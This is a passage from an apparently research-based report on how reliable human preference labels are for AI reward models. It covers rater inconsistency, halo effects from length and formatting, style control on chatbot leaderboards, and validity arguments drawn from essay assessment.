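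People often report no preference when given that option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 usable judgments (18%) were "about the same". In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), 32.7% of participants had no preference between a human's annotations of ableist language and an AI's. Someone who picks this option may have judged the two equally good or may have had no basis for judging. Separate options for "equally good" and "can't judge" would distinguish these cases.

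Asking labelers to explain their choices is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify some of their choices. Four times per person, the study showed them the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. People did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. One participant praised an answer they had rejected, about why Lucifer is called the morning star, as "specific and accurate" although it was wrong.

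These people may still have had a preference. They could no longer see the two responses side by side, and Wu counted an objection only if a participant explicitly wrote that they had not chosen the response. Some may have noticed the swap without saying so, since 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, several of them only in a questionnaire at the end. But a fluent justification is weak evidence that the label beside it reflects a considered choice.

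### Opinions that people don't hold

Ghafouri and colleagues base their argument on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can sharply change a survey's results.

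People form a constructed preference while answering, from whatever seems relevant at the time. For example, they react differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. They may also choose A over B but score B higher when rating each separately. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A.

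Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses in their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a request to an AI is from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

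Neither percentage is a firm estimate. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used far more pairs from PRISM, 55% were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. In four of the seven pairs of similar requests in PluriHarms, one request really was worse than the other, so some of the differences in score were justified.

The clearest cases are the 44 in PRISM where someone rated an identical response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, such as one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" They classified 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four looked like mistakes, and one looked like a real but unsettled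 opinion.

These categories are the researchers' interpretations. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so their definition largely explains why they classed all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

PluriHarms provides a test of wording, because three of the seven pairs made what the researchers considered the same request in different words.

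| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their score greatly, but the changes almost canceled out in the average. More raters would solve that problem. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and more raters would only give a more precise estimate of the wording's effect. But the two reactor requests may not be fully equivalent. One is about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the other is about how to maximize power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal.

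### What filtering inconsistent raters changed

The paper's best-known result is that removing the less consistent raters in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Here Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency differently. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance of random sets of the same person's scores:

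inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means a person's scores within a theme are as scattered as a random selection of scores. Most people's ratios were below 1, so their scores were less scattered than random selection would produce.

The 13.2-point gap is between the half of raters with lower ratios and the half with higher ones. The more consistent half considered the requests more harmful. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

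To study majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and checked whether most of them gave a score above 50. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts (18.6% of about 91) when they drew from only the more consistent half of the raters instead of all raters, and for 11 when they drew from only the less consistent half. Drawing from a random half would also change some verdicts on prompts with scores near 50, so inconsistency may not explain all 17 changes.

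Careful distinctions can also raise the ratio, even when a rater is consistent. Suppose one person scores five requests about self-harm at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the requests range from cautious questions to explicit instructions. Another person gives all five 100. The second person's ratio is zero and the first person's is much higher, although the first may have read more carefully. Strict raters are more likely to reach the top of the scale, where scores can't vary. This could partly explain why people with lower ratios gave higher harm scores (a correlation of −0.65).

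The result still shows that removing inconsistent raters can make a dataset stricter, so it isn't a neutral cleaning step. It doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are correct, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Screening people in advance would probably not help much, because demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

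### From ratings to choices

Both datasets consist of ratings, and some of their inconsistency should disappear in pairwise choices. A person may rate a greeting 50 one day to mean "nothing special" and 100 another day to mean "nothing wrong". This shift affects both responses in a comparison, so it cancels, as a judge's severity does.

When labelers have no preference, their choices don't cancel out. As with ties that labelers can't record, people who don't care which of two greetings is better may all pick the longer one, and the reward model then learns a preference that none of them holds. Labelers may also form a preference only while comparing the answers, so it can depend on what they consider at the time. A labeler comparing a neutral answer with an opinionated one may think about balance one day and evasiveness the next.

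Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract survey question, and that people's judgments are probably valid when the difference in quality is clear. The kidney study supports this, since people almost never changed their minds on the uncontroversial pairs. But the pairs that developers collect are often much closer in quality.

### When pooling helps and when it fails

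Education researchers often see variety among judges as a strength, because a scale built from many judges' decisions covers more of the construct than any single judge could. *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* (2022) describes the final rank order as a consensus that draws on what each judge notices. *Validity of comparative judgement to assess academic writing* (2019) found, from the reasons judges gave, that they differ in how they think of good writing.

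Suppose half the judges care mainly about argument and the other half about style. Essay A is better than essay B on both, by 2 logits for the first group and 1 logit for the second. A wins 88% of the first group's comparisons and 73% of the second's, or about 81% overall, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4 logits. This is a sensible summary because argument and style are both part of good writing and neither group dislikes what the other rewards. For it to be reliable, each essay must also be judged by enough people from both groups. A training pair with one label reflects only one person's emphasis.

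Pooling labelers' judgments can hide the fact that they want opposite things. Suppose 60% of labelers firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 logits. It would fit the same gap if every labeler leaned slightly toward A and chose it 60% of the time.

| | 60% firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B | Everyone leans toward A |
|---|---|---|
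| Fitted gap | 0.41 logits | 0.41 logits |
| Two different labelers agree | 52% | 52% |
| The same labeler repeats a choice | 100% | 52% |
| People who get their choice if everyone receives A | 60% | 60% |
| People who get their choice if each receives their usual favorite | 100% | 60% |

When 60% of labelers choose output A over output B, 60% may firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or every labeler may only lean toward A. Agreement between labelers can't distinguish these cases, however many labelers there are, but showing the same labelers the pair again can. The difference affects what the developer should do. If the split is firm, giving everyone A fails the same 40% of people each time, and a model that could identify them could satisfy everyone. If everyone only leans toward A, there is nothing to gain from giving different people different outputs.

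Labelers often disagree in preference data. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs on which labelers preferred opposite responses, excluding pairs where nobody felt strongly. The disputed pairs that remained made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read a sample of them and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, sometimes several for one pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
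|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than labelers' mistakes. This seems to contradict Ghafouri and colleagues, who warn that many judgments may not be preferences. The causes in the table don't settle the question, because they come from reading the responses, not from asking the labelers again. For example, if two answers differ mainly in length, people who firmly want brevity and people who don't care could produce the same split vote.

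### Models that keep disagreement visible

In principle, an ordinary reward model could learn to predict a 60% preference for one response when people are divided and a 90% preference when nearly everyone agrees. Zhang and colleagues found that their models predicted about equally strong preferences for both kinds of pairs, even after training on every label instead of the majority choice. An AI judge similarly chose a winner for 73.8% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

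A distributional reward model predicts a range of opinions about each response instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues propose a version that outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and treats the difference between two responses' scores as normally distributed. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference.

Suppose the average difference is 0.25 in favor of A. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 79% of labelers will call a tie and almost none will feel strongly. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 27% will strongly prefer A and 19% will strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model can express this contrast only through the chance of a win.

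Zhang and colleagues tested how well different models predicted labelers' choices and identified pairs with strong preferences on both sides. On the second measure, random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Accuracy on labelers' choices | Identifying divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 |
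| Average and variance, wins and losses only | 53.3% | 0.549 |
| Average and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 |

The best version predicted choices as well as the ordinary models and was better at finding disputes, though its score of 0.615 for finding them is modest. Variance is hard to estimate from wins and losses alone, because doubling both the average difference and the standard deviation leaves the chance of a win unchanged. The best version used ties, strength of preference and several labels per pair. Once trained, it can flag likely disputes among new pairs that have only one label or none.

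A normal curve has a single peak, so it can represent a firm 60–40 split only as a wide spread of opinion. On HelpSteer2, where people rated each response from 1 to 5, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the share of people who would give each rating. These predicted shares can peak at both ends of the scale. The model identified disputes better than the average-and-variance model did (0.648 against 0.582), but it predicted choices slightly less accurately. Neither model can distinguish disagreement over settled values from disagreement among people who would change their answers tomorrow, unless some labelers judge the same pair twice.

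Personalization means predicting what a particular person will prefer. To learn each labeler's taste, a developer has to record who made each choice and collect enough choices from each person. Those choices also have to be stable, because otherwise there is no consistent taste for a model to learn.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead gives the reward model stored facts about the user along with the two responses. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose choices it had not trained on, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge with access to the same facts. It needs no earlier labels from a new user, but it needs personal information, and its training labels must come from people judging answers to their own questions. It also applies the same weights to everyone, so it will still average the tastes of two people with similar stored facts, even if one likes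 long answers and the other likes short ones.

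## Testing for halo effects and surface features

Agreement rates, infit and repeated pairs can't reveal a bias that most labelers share, such as a preference for long answers. To find one, a developer has to examine the answers as well as the labelers' choices.

A surface feature such as length or neat formatting can sway a labeler's choice in two ways. Some labelers like the feature itself. They may pick an answer with bullet points because it is pleasant to read, while knowing that the other answer is just as accurate. Other labelers see the bullet points and come to believe that the answer is more accurate than it is. This is a halo effect, in which an impression of one feature, or of the whole answer, affects the judgment of other features. In the Sydney example, a labeler who took the long answer's confidence as a sign that it was right showed a halo effect, while one who knew that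 the capital is Canberra and chose the long answer anyway showed a preference for length.

A developer may be happy to train a model on labelers' real preference for readable formatting, since users probably share it. But a halo effect is a mistake by the labeler's own standards, because the labeler wanted the more accurate answer and would choose differently after checking.

### Why a single choice hides a halo

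Researchers usually look for halo effects in rubric scores. Suppose labelers score 200 answers for accuracy and for clarity, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. This could happen without a halo effect, because a writer who explains things clearly may also get the facts right. But if fact-checkers score the same answers for accuracy, editors separately score them for clarity, and the correlation is only 0.3, the labelers' impression of one quality probably influenced their scores for the other.

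A preference label records only an overall choice, so it provides no separate ratings of accuracy and clarity to correlate when testing for a halo effect. A labeler who weighed the two separately can give the same label as one who decided after the first paragraph.

Asking the same labeler for both a choice and rubric scores doesn't fully solve the problem of halo effects. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,168 comparisons of AI answers to medical questions in which clinicians had also scored both answers. The clinicians scored their chosen answer lower than the rejected one on accuracy only 2.1% of the time, and on harmlessness only 4.0% of the time. They may have chosen carefully, but a halo effect would also produce such low rates, because someone who likes an answer overall tends to score it well on everything.

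### Spelling errors and the score for argument

Education researchers have exposed halo effects by changing one feature of a text and asking for scores on the others. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) took four essays by secondary pupils learning English, two strong and two weak. They made two versions of each, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and one with seven. Fifty-one trainee teachers each scored all four essays, two with few errors and two with many.

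| Scale (1 to 4 points) | Few errors | Many errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 | 1.40 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 | 0.58 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 | 0.43 |
| Organization of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 | 0.32 |
| Task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 | 0.29 |
| Support of arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 | 0.20 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 | 0.17 |

Only the last difference was small enough to be due to chance. The spelling score should have dropped. The drop in the grammar score is harder to classify, because the planted errors included missing full stops and misplaced commas, which some teachers might reasonably count as grammar. Support of arguments is a cleaner test, since both versions made the same arguments. Strong essays scored 0.78 points higher than weak ones on that scale, so six extra spelling errors per 100 words lowered the score by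 about a quarter of the difference between a good essay and a failing one.

Jansen and colleagues then had 30 new trainees read a warning, before scoring the essays, that spelling errors strongly influence teachers. Another 36 read only a request to be balanced and fair. Having many errors lowered an essay's score for support of arguments by 0.07 points in the warned group and by about 0.61 in the other. (The published table of averages seems to have two pairs of columns swapped, so these figures follow the reading that fits the significance tests.) The warning also seemed to help with vocabulary and task completion, but those results are significant only in a one-sided test. It made almost no difference to the scores for organization. A warning is easy to add to labeling instructions, so a developer may as well include one, but it won't remove every halo effect.

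Four altered essays can't show how common the problem is in ordinary writing. For *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) used unaltered stories by sixth-graders learning English. Each of 200 trainee primary teachers scored four stories on nine criteria. Two trained experts had already scored the same stories. The researchers predicted the teachers' scores on each criterion from the experts' scores on all nine. If teachers judge grammar separately, their scores for correct grammar should depend only on the experts' scores for correct grammar.

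| Experts' score for | Weight in the teachers' score for correct grammar |
|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary | 0.24 |
| Links between sentences | 0.16 |
| Punctuation | 0.11 |
| Correct grammar | 0.10 (not significant) |

The weights are in standard deviations. Spelling and vocabulary each influenced the scores on seven of the eight other criteria. The teachers' grammar scores correlated fairly well with the experts' (0.50), but the teachers seem to have relied mostly on spelling and vocabulary, which tend to be good in the same stories as grammar. Similarly, a labeler who never checks facts could still give accuracy scores that match a fact-checker's fairly well.

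The method treats the experts' scores as correct. Any error in their grammar scores would shift some of the weight onto related criteria, so the real halo effect may be smaller than the estimate in the table.

### Blank answers and poor handwriting

Comparative judgment produces no separate scores for spelling or argument, so researchers have to change a feature of the work deliberately and look for the effect in the fitted scale. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, did this with a physical education exam that pupils in England take at 16. None of the exam's 60 marks depend on spelling or neatness.

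The researchers chose 40 scripts, ten for each of four features. For three of the features, a volunteer copied each script by hand twice, once faithfully and once with changes, so that both versions were in the same handwriting. Depending on the feature, the changed version had corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar, no crossings-out or stray insertions, or blanks in place of some of the wrong answers. For the fourth feature, a volunteer copied by hand a script that was hard to read, and the researchers compared the copy with the original.

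Ten judges, all experienced markers of this exam, each ranked 20 packs of four scripts from best to worst. The packs also contained 40 unaltered scripts from the previous year. No judge saw both versions of a script or knew about the alterations. Chambers and Cunningham fitted a scale to the rankings with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model and compared the values of each script's two versions. One logit on this scale equalled about five marks.

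| Change | Effect in logits | Effect in marks | 95% range in marks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks instead of wrong answers | −1.04 | −5.2 | −9.6 to −0.8 | 0.026 |
| Easier handwriting | +0.93 | +4.65 | −0.1 to +9.4 | 0.054 |
| Corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | +1.25 | −2.3 to +4.8 | 0.444 |
| Neater appearance | +0.19 | +0.95 | −6.4 to +8.3 | 0.776 |

The ranges follow from the published standard errors. A wrong answer and a blank both earn zero marks, so a marker would give both versions of a script the same total. But a gap of 1.04 logits means judges would prefer the version with wrong answers about 74% of the time.

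With only ten scripts per feature, all four results are imprecise. If none of the changes had an effect, the chance that at least one of four tests would give a p-value as low as 0.026 is about 10%. The results for spelling and appearance don't show that judges ignored these features. Neater appearance could raise a script's mark by eight or lower it by six, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about its effect.

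The result for blanks is more believable because an earlier experiment found a difference in the same direction. As Chambers and Cunningham describe it, Bramley made 40 pairs of chemistry scripts in 2009, and the two scripts in each pair differed in one of four features. Scripts with blanks ranked about two marks lower than scripts with wrong answers, although this difference was not significant. The quality of the written English made little difference. Judges also ranked a script higher when more of its marks came from questions that tested "good chemistry". That preference may well be a strength, since the exam is supposed to measure chemistry.

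The judges' remarks suggest that poor handwriting affects judgments in more than one way. Chambers and Cunningham watched each judge for half an hour and asked them to think aloud. One could not make out a word and guessed it "might say hamstrings". This judge lost information, which is a different problem from a halo effect. Another called the handwriting in one script "lovely" and said this helps a marker. A third admitted that neat writing can create a favorable prejudice, but thought this was less obvious when marking one question at a time than when reading a whole paper. The estimate of 4.65 marks combines all these effects.

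None of the usual checks would have raised an alarm. Scale separation reliability was 0.8, and every judge's infit was between 0.59 and 0.98.

Spelling clearly affected Jansen and colleagues' trainees but had no clear effect on these judges. The judges had years of practice with a mark scheme that ignores spelling, while the trainees were assessing a language, where spelling matters. Labelers of AI output are probably more like the trainees, since few have spent years applying one standard.

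### Confidence, length and formatting in AI answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a halo effect when they checked crowdworkers' attention by sometimes showing them an answer the model had written for a different request. The instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, so crowdworkers should have marked these answers as irrelevant but no less accurate. They still marked them as containing more factual errors and as contradicting themselves more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick opinion of the whole answer and then find the faults they expect.

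They also tested confident tone by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. One group of crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, another rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Across all the answers, assertiveness and overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68.

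The instructions changed more than the tone of the answers. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, though the main analysis excluded them. Comparing the crowdworkers with the researchers partly controls for these differences, because the researchers judged the same altered answers. But the researchers knew the hypothesis they were testing, and the models date from 2023.

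There is less evidence about fluency. Language errors were too rare in Hosking and colleagues' data to affect the overall ratings, and are probably even rarer in current models' output.

JudgmentBench attributed about two-thirds of the excellent answers' advantage to length, based on a reversal test that is the closest thing to an experiment on length with fixed content. Elhassan and colleagues' data on clinicians show how hard it is to separate length from quality without such a test. They predicted the clinicians' choices from different sets of features and measured the fit on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

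| Features used to predict the choice | Fit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing, or referring the user to a doctor or emergency care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features (length, clarity and completeness) explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety (accuracy and harmlessness) does. But these two main sets overlap, so together they explain only 0.731, far less than they would if they were unrelated. Surface features add only 0.18 to what safety explains, and safety adds only 0.14 to what surface features explain. The two sets share the remaining 0.41. Completeness is also an odd choice of surface feature, since leaving out a warning makes a medical answer worse.

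### Planted pairs

The most direct way to test whether a surface feature affects labelers' judgments is to make a second version of an answer that differs only in that feature, then see whether labelers judge the two differently. Software can remove bold type or headings without changing the wording. Tone and length are harder to change in isolation. A longer version, for example, must add either content or padding.

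The simplest design shows raters the same answer with and without bold type, side by side. If bold type makes no difference, each version should win half the time. If it adds 0.2 logits, the bold version should win 55% of the time, and a developer needs about 780 labels for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many labels. The labels should cover many different answers, because 780 labels on one answer would show only how people respond to bold type in that answer.

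Labelers who compare two texts that differ only in formatting may guess the purpose of the test. Their choices show whether they like bold type, but not how much it would count against a real difference in content. A more realistic test compares each version with the same rival answer, using different labelers for each version, much as Chambers and Cunningham did with their scripts. If the plain version wins 50% of the time and the bold one 55%, bold type is worth about 0.2 logits. Detecting this difference takes about 1,570 labels per version, for a total four times that of the side-by-side design.

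Planted pairs can also distinguish a halo effect from a plain preference. The developer asks half the labelers which answer is better and the other half which is more accurate. Bold type can't make a text more accurate, so if the bold version also gains on accuracy, the labelers are showing a halo effect. If it gains only when labelers are asked which answer is better, they probably just like bold type.

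A developer can test labelers by planting faults in answers instead of adding decoration. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) built a set of deliberately flawed answers and had crowdworkers, experts and AI models compare them. Like a hard attention check, such a set can show which faults labelers forgive.

### Regression with style terms

Planting requires new labels. A leaderboard that already has millions of votes can instead estimate the effect of style statistically, which its operators call style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the method to that leaderboard. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each style feature:

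log-odds that X wins = (x − y) + γd

Here x and y are the models' quality values, d is the difference in style between their two answers, and γ is the advantage that goes with a one-unit difference. With several features, each has its own γ and d. The software estimates the quality values and every γ together, then ranks the models by their quality values alone.

Suppose models X and Y meet in 1,000 votes, and d is 1 when X's answer is longer and −1 when Y's is.

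| | Votes | X wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's answer is longer | 800 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Y's answer is longer | 200 | 45% | −0.20 |
| All votes | 1,000 | 61% | 0.45 |

The model has to satisfy two equations:

(x − y) + γ = 0.62

(x − y) − γ = −0.20

Adding them gives x − y = 0.21, so γ = 0.41. Style control reduces X's lead from 0.45 logits, or about 78 Arena points, to about 36 points. With that smaller lead, X would win 55% of votes between answers of equal length.

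Real leaderboards measure how much the two answers differ on each surface feature. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) follows Chatbot Arena in using length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. It divides each difference by the total for the two answers, so answers of 600 and 400 words differ by 200 / 1,000, or 0.2, before rescaling. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the method that adds the number of emoji and a five-step scale of sentiment from very negative to very positive.

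The most detailed recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which fitted style terms to about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. For each feature, the table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it has more of that feature than the other answer, by one standard deviation of the difference between paired answers.

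| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

These effects are modest. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, an 11% increase in the odds would mean that the one with more bold type wins 53% of the time. The estimates for formatting shrink as more features are added to the model. Long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold type, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes some of the effects of the others. In the last column, the estimate for lists is no longer distinguishable from zero. Readability made little difference, and the analysis did not measure fluency.

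Small effects can still move a model many places when scores are close. Adjusting for every feature moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Bold type mattered less when people had talked to the models for longer. In the full model, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single exchange but only 3.1% after several. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what a model can do. But users choose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may differ in other ways.

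Careful labeling may reduce the influence of style too. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on Chatbot Arena votes and on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators follow written guidelines. Style terms changed the results considerably for the votes but hardly at all for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's annotators may still care about length, which probably caused many of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues read. Style terms detect only preferences that most labelers share, so if some annotators favor long answers and others short ones, their preferences cancel out and γ is close to zero.

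### When better answers are also longer

The regression can't show why longer answers win. In the example of X and Y, suppose voters ignore length and reward only completeness, and the longer answer in each pair is the one that covers more of what the user needs. The 1,000 votes would be the same, and so would the estimate of 0.41 for γ. But X would deserve its whole lead of 78 points, and style control would have wrongly removed 42 of them.

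If longer answers win partly because they are more complete and partly because they look impressive, the right figure is between 36 and 78. Collecting more votes of the same kind will not narrow this range.

Some of the Compar:IA results suggest that style terms remove real quality. Extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, but only 6.3% among longer ones. Short answers are more likely to have left something out, which would explain the difference, whereas a simple preference for length would have little reason to weaken above the median. Blocks of code raised the odds by 13.1% on programming requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks, so voters seem to have rewarded code where it was useful. These breakdowns are exploratory, and the task categories came from simple keyword rules.

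Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether style control makes the ranking agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven tests they used. The correlation with the broadest test, an index covering 38 of the models, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the seven differences was statistically clear, and the index did not cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so we can't use it to judge whether those models' large moves in the ranking were justified. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with its sentiment terms, since positive answers may also be better.

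Over-correction affects some models more than others because their styles differ. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares 18 recent models on a scale where 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than one model's own answers to the same prompt, and 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs. The models scored 0.91 for overall meaning but only 0.24 for use of headings. A model that nearly always uses headings receives the average penalty each time, even when the headings help the reader. In the Compar:IA data, the full adjustment lowered one heavy formatter, gpt-oss-120b, by 48 places.

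Style control can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the features it measures, and a confident tone is much harder to measure than the number of headings. A model that learns to sound certain without writing more or adding bold type would keep the whole advantage it gains from sounding certain.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and running experiments that vary the formatting of identical content. The experimental results could replace the γ that the regression estimates from ordinary votes. Suppose an experiment found that length alone gives the longer answer an advantage of 0.1 logits, not 0.41. X's answer is longer in 80% of votes and shorter in 20%, a net difference of 60 percentage points, so length would account for about 0.06 logits of its lead. X would then lead by about 67 points, which is closer to the raw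 lead of 78 than to the 36 that style control gives.

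## Checking that judges recognize the quality they are asked about

Style control can remove the average advantage of longer answers, but the preference that remains may not be for quality. If labelers usually agree when comparing medical answers of equal length and format, they may be recognizing good medicine, or they may like a reassuring tone that nobody measured. Developers can't rule out every irrelevant feature, so they also need positive evidence that labelers can recognize the quality in question.

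### A chain of claims

Language testers organize such evidence into a validity argument, a chain of claims from judges' choices to the use of the scores. *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements* (Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, 2025) applies Knoch and Chapelle's (2018) six-link chain to a national English test for Austrian pupils in Year 8. The table puts the claims in plain words, with examples of evidence for each.

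| Link | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The scores separate better work from worse | Reliability, agreement with trained raters |
| Generalization | Other judges would produce similar scores | A second group of judges |
| Explanation | Judges respond to relevant features | Judges' reasons, experiments that change one feature |
| Extrapolation | The scores reflect ability beyond this task | Other writing by the same pupils |
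| Decision | The scores suit the decisions that rest on them | Error rates near a pass mark |
| Consequence | Using the scores does more good than harm | Effects on teaching and pupils |

A failure at one link undermines the later ones. The labelers who preferred the confident answer about Sydney would pass the first two checks that rely on agreement but fail the third, and collecting more of their choices would not fix this.

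Published arguments often give little evidence for their final step. Sickinger and colleagues have data on reliability and on judges' reasons. For the final step, they suggest that involving many teachers in judging could improve teaching, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

The chain also has to be rebuilt for each use. Bouwer, Van Steendam and Lesterhuis, in *Guidelines for the validation of writing assessment*, explain that no general rules can guarantee validity because researchers interpret and use scores in different ways. For example, Arena's votes might support choosing a chatbot for casual questions, but a hospital would need new evidence for at least the last three links.

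Sickinger and colleagues report that some advocates of comparative judgment reject the third link, arguing that a scale can be valid even if nobody understands why the judges chose as they did. Bramley disagrees in the editorial of Research Matters' *Comparative Judgement in educational assessment* (2022), where he asks for confidence that the method gives the right result "for the right reasons". He points out that a first impression of a person, like a comparative judgment, is quick, holistic and intuitive, and that stereotypes can distort it. His position seems stronger, because a judge who rewards vocabulary instead of argument will usually pick the right essay when the better-argued essay also has the better vocabulary, but will start to make mistakes when it doesn't.

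### The reasons judges give

The most common way to study the third link is to ask judges to explain their choices. In *Validity of comparative judgement to assess academic writing*, 11 researchers compared 41 papers by students on an academic writing course. Most of the reasons they gave matched the course's description of good writing. Together the judges covered the whole description, but only some of them mentioned language errors or the discussion section.

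*When teachers compare argumentative texts* (Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues, 2018) reports on 596 explanations from 27 Belgian teachers. About 61% mentioned the text's organization and 59% mentioned the argument. Only 1% relied entirely on rule-based reasons, such as spelling, references or layout. Under the official goals, pupils are also expected to write for an audience and use what they already know, but each of these came up in only about 5% of explanations. The teachers may have considered audience under another name, such as style, or neglected part of the construct.

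A larger study, *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores*, looked for types of judge in the explanations given by 64 people, who made 2,599 comparisons. The 27 teachers seem to be among the 64, since the numbers and years of experience match, so the two studies are probably not independent.

| Type of judge | Number | Mentioned organization | Mentioned language use | Mentioned use of sources | Mentioned layout |
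|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-focused | 22 | 71% | 36% | 16% | 15% |
| Narrowly focused | 21 | 41% | 13% | 6% | 9% |
| Source-focused | 12 | 46% | 15% | 34% | 12% |
| Broadly focused | 9 | 71% | 28% | 33% | 49% |

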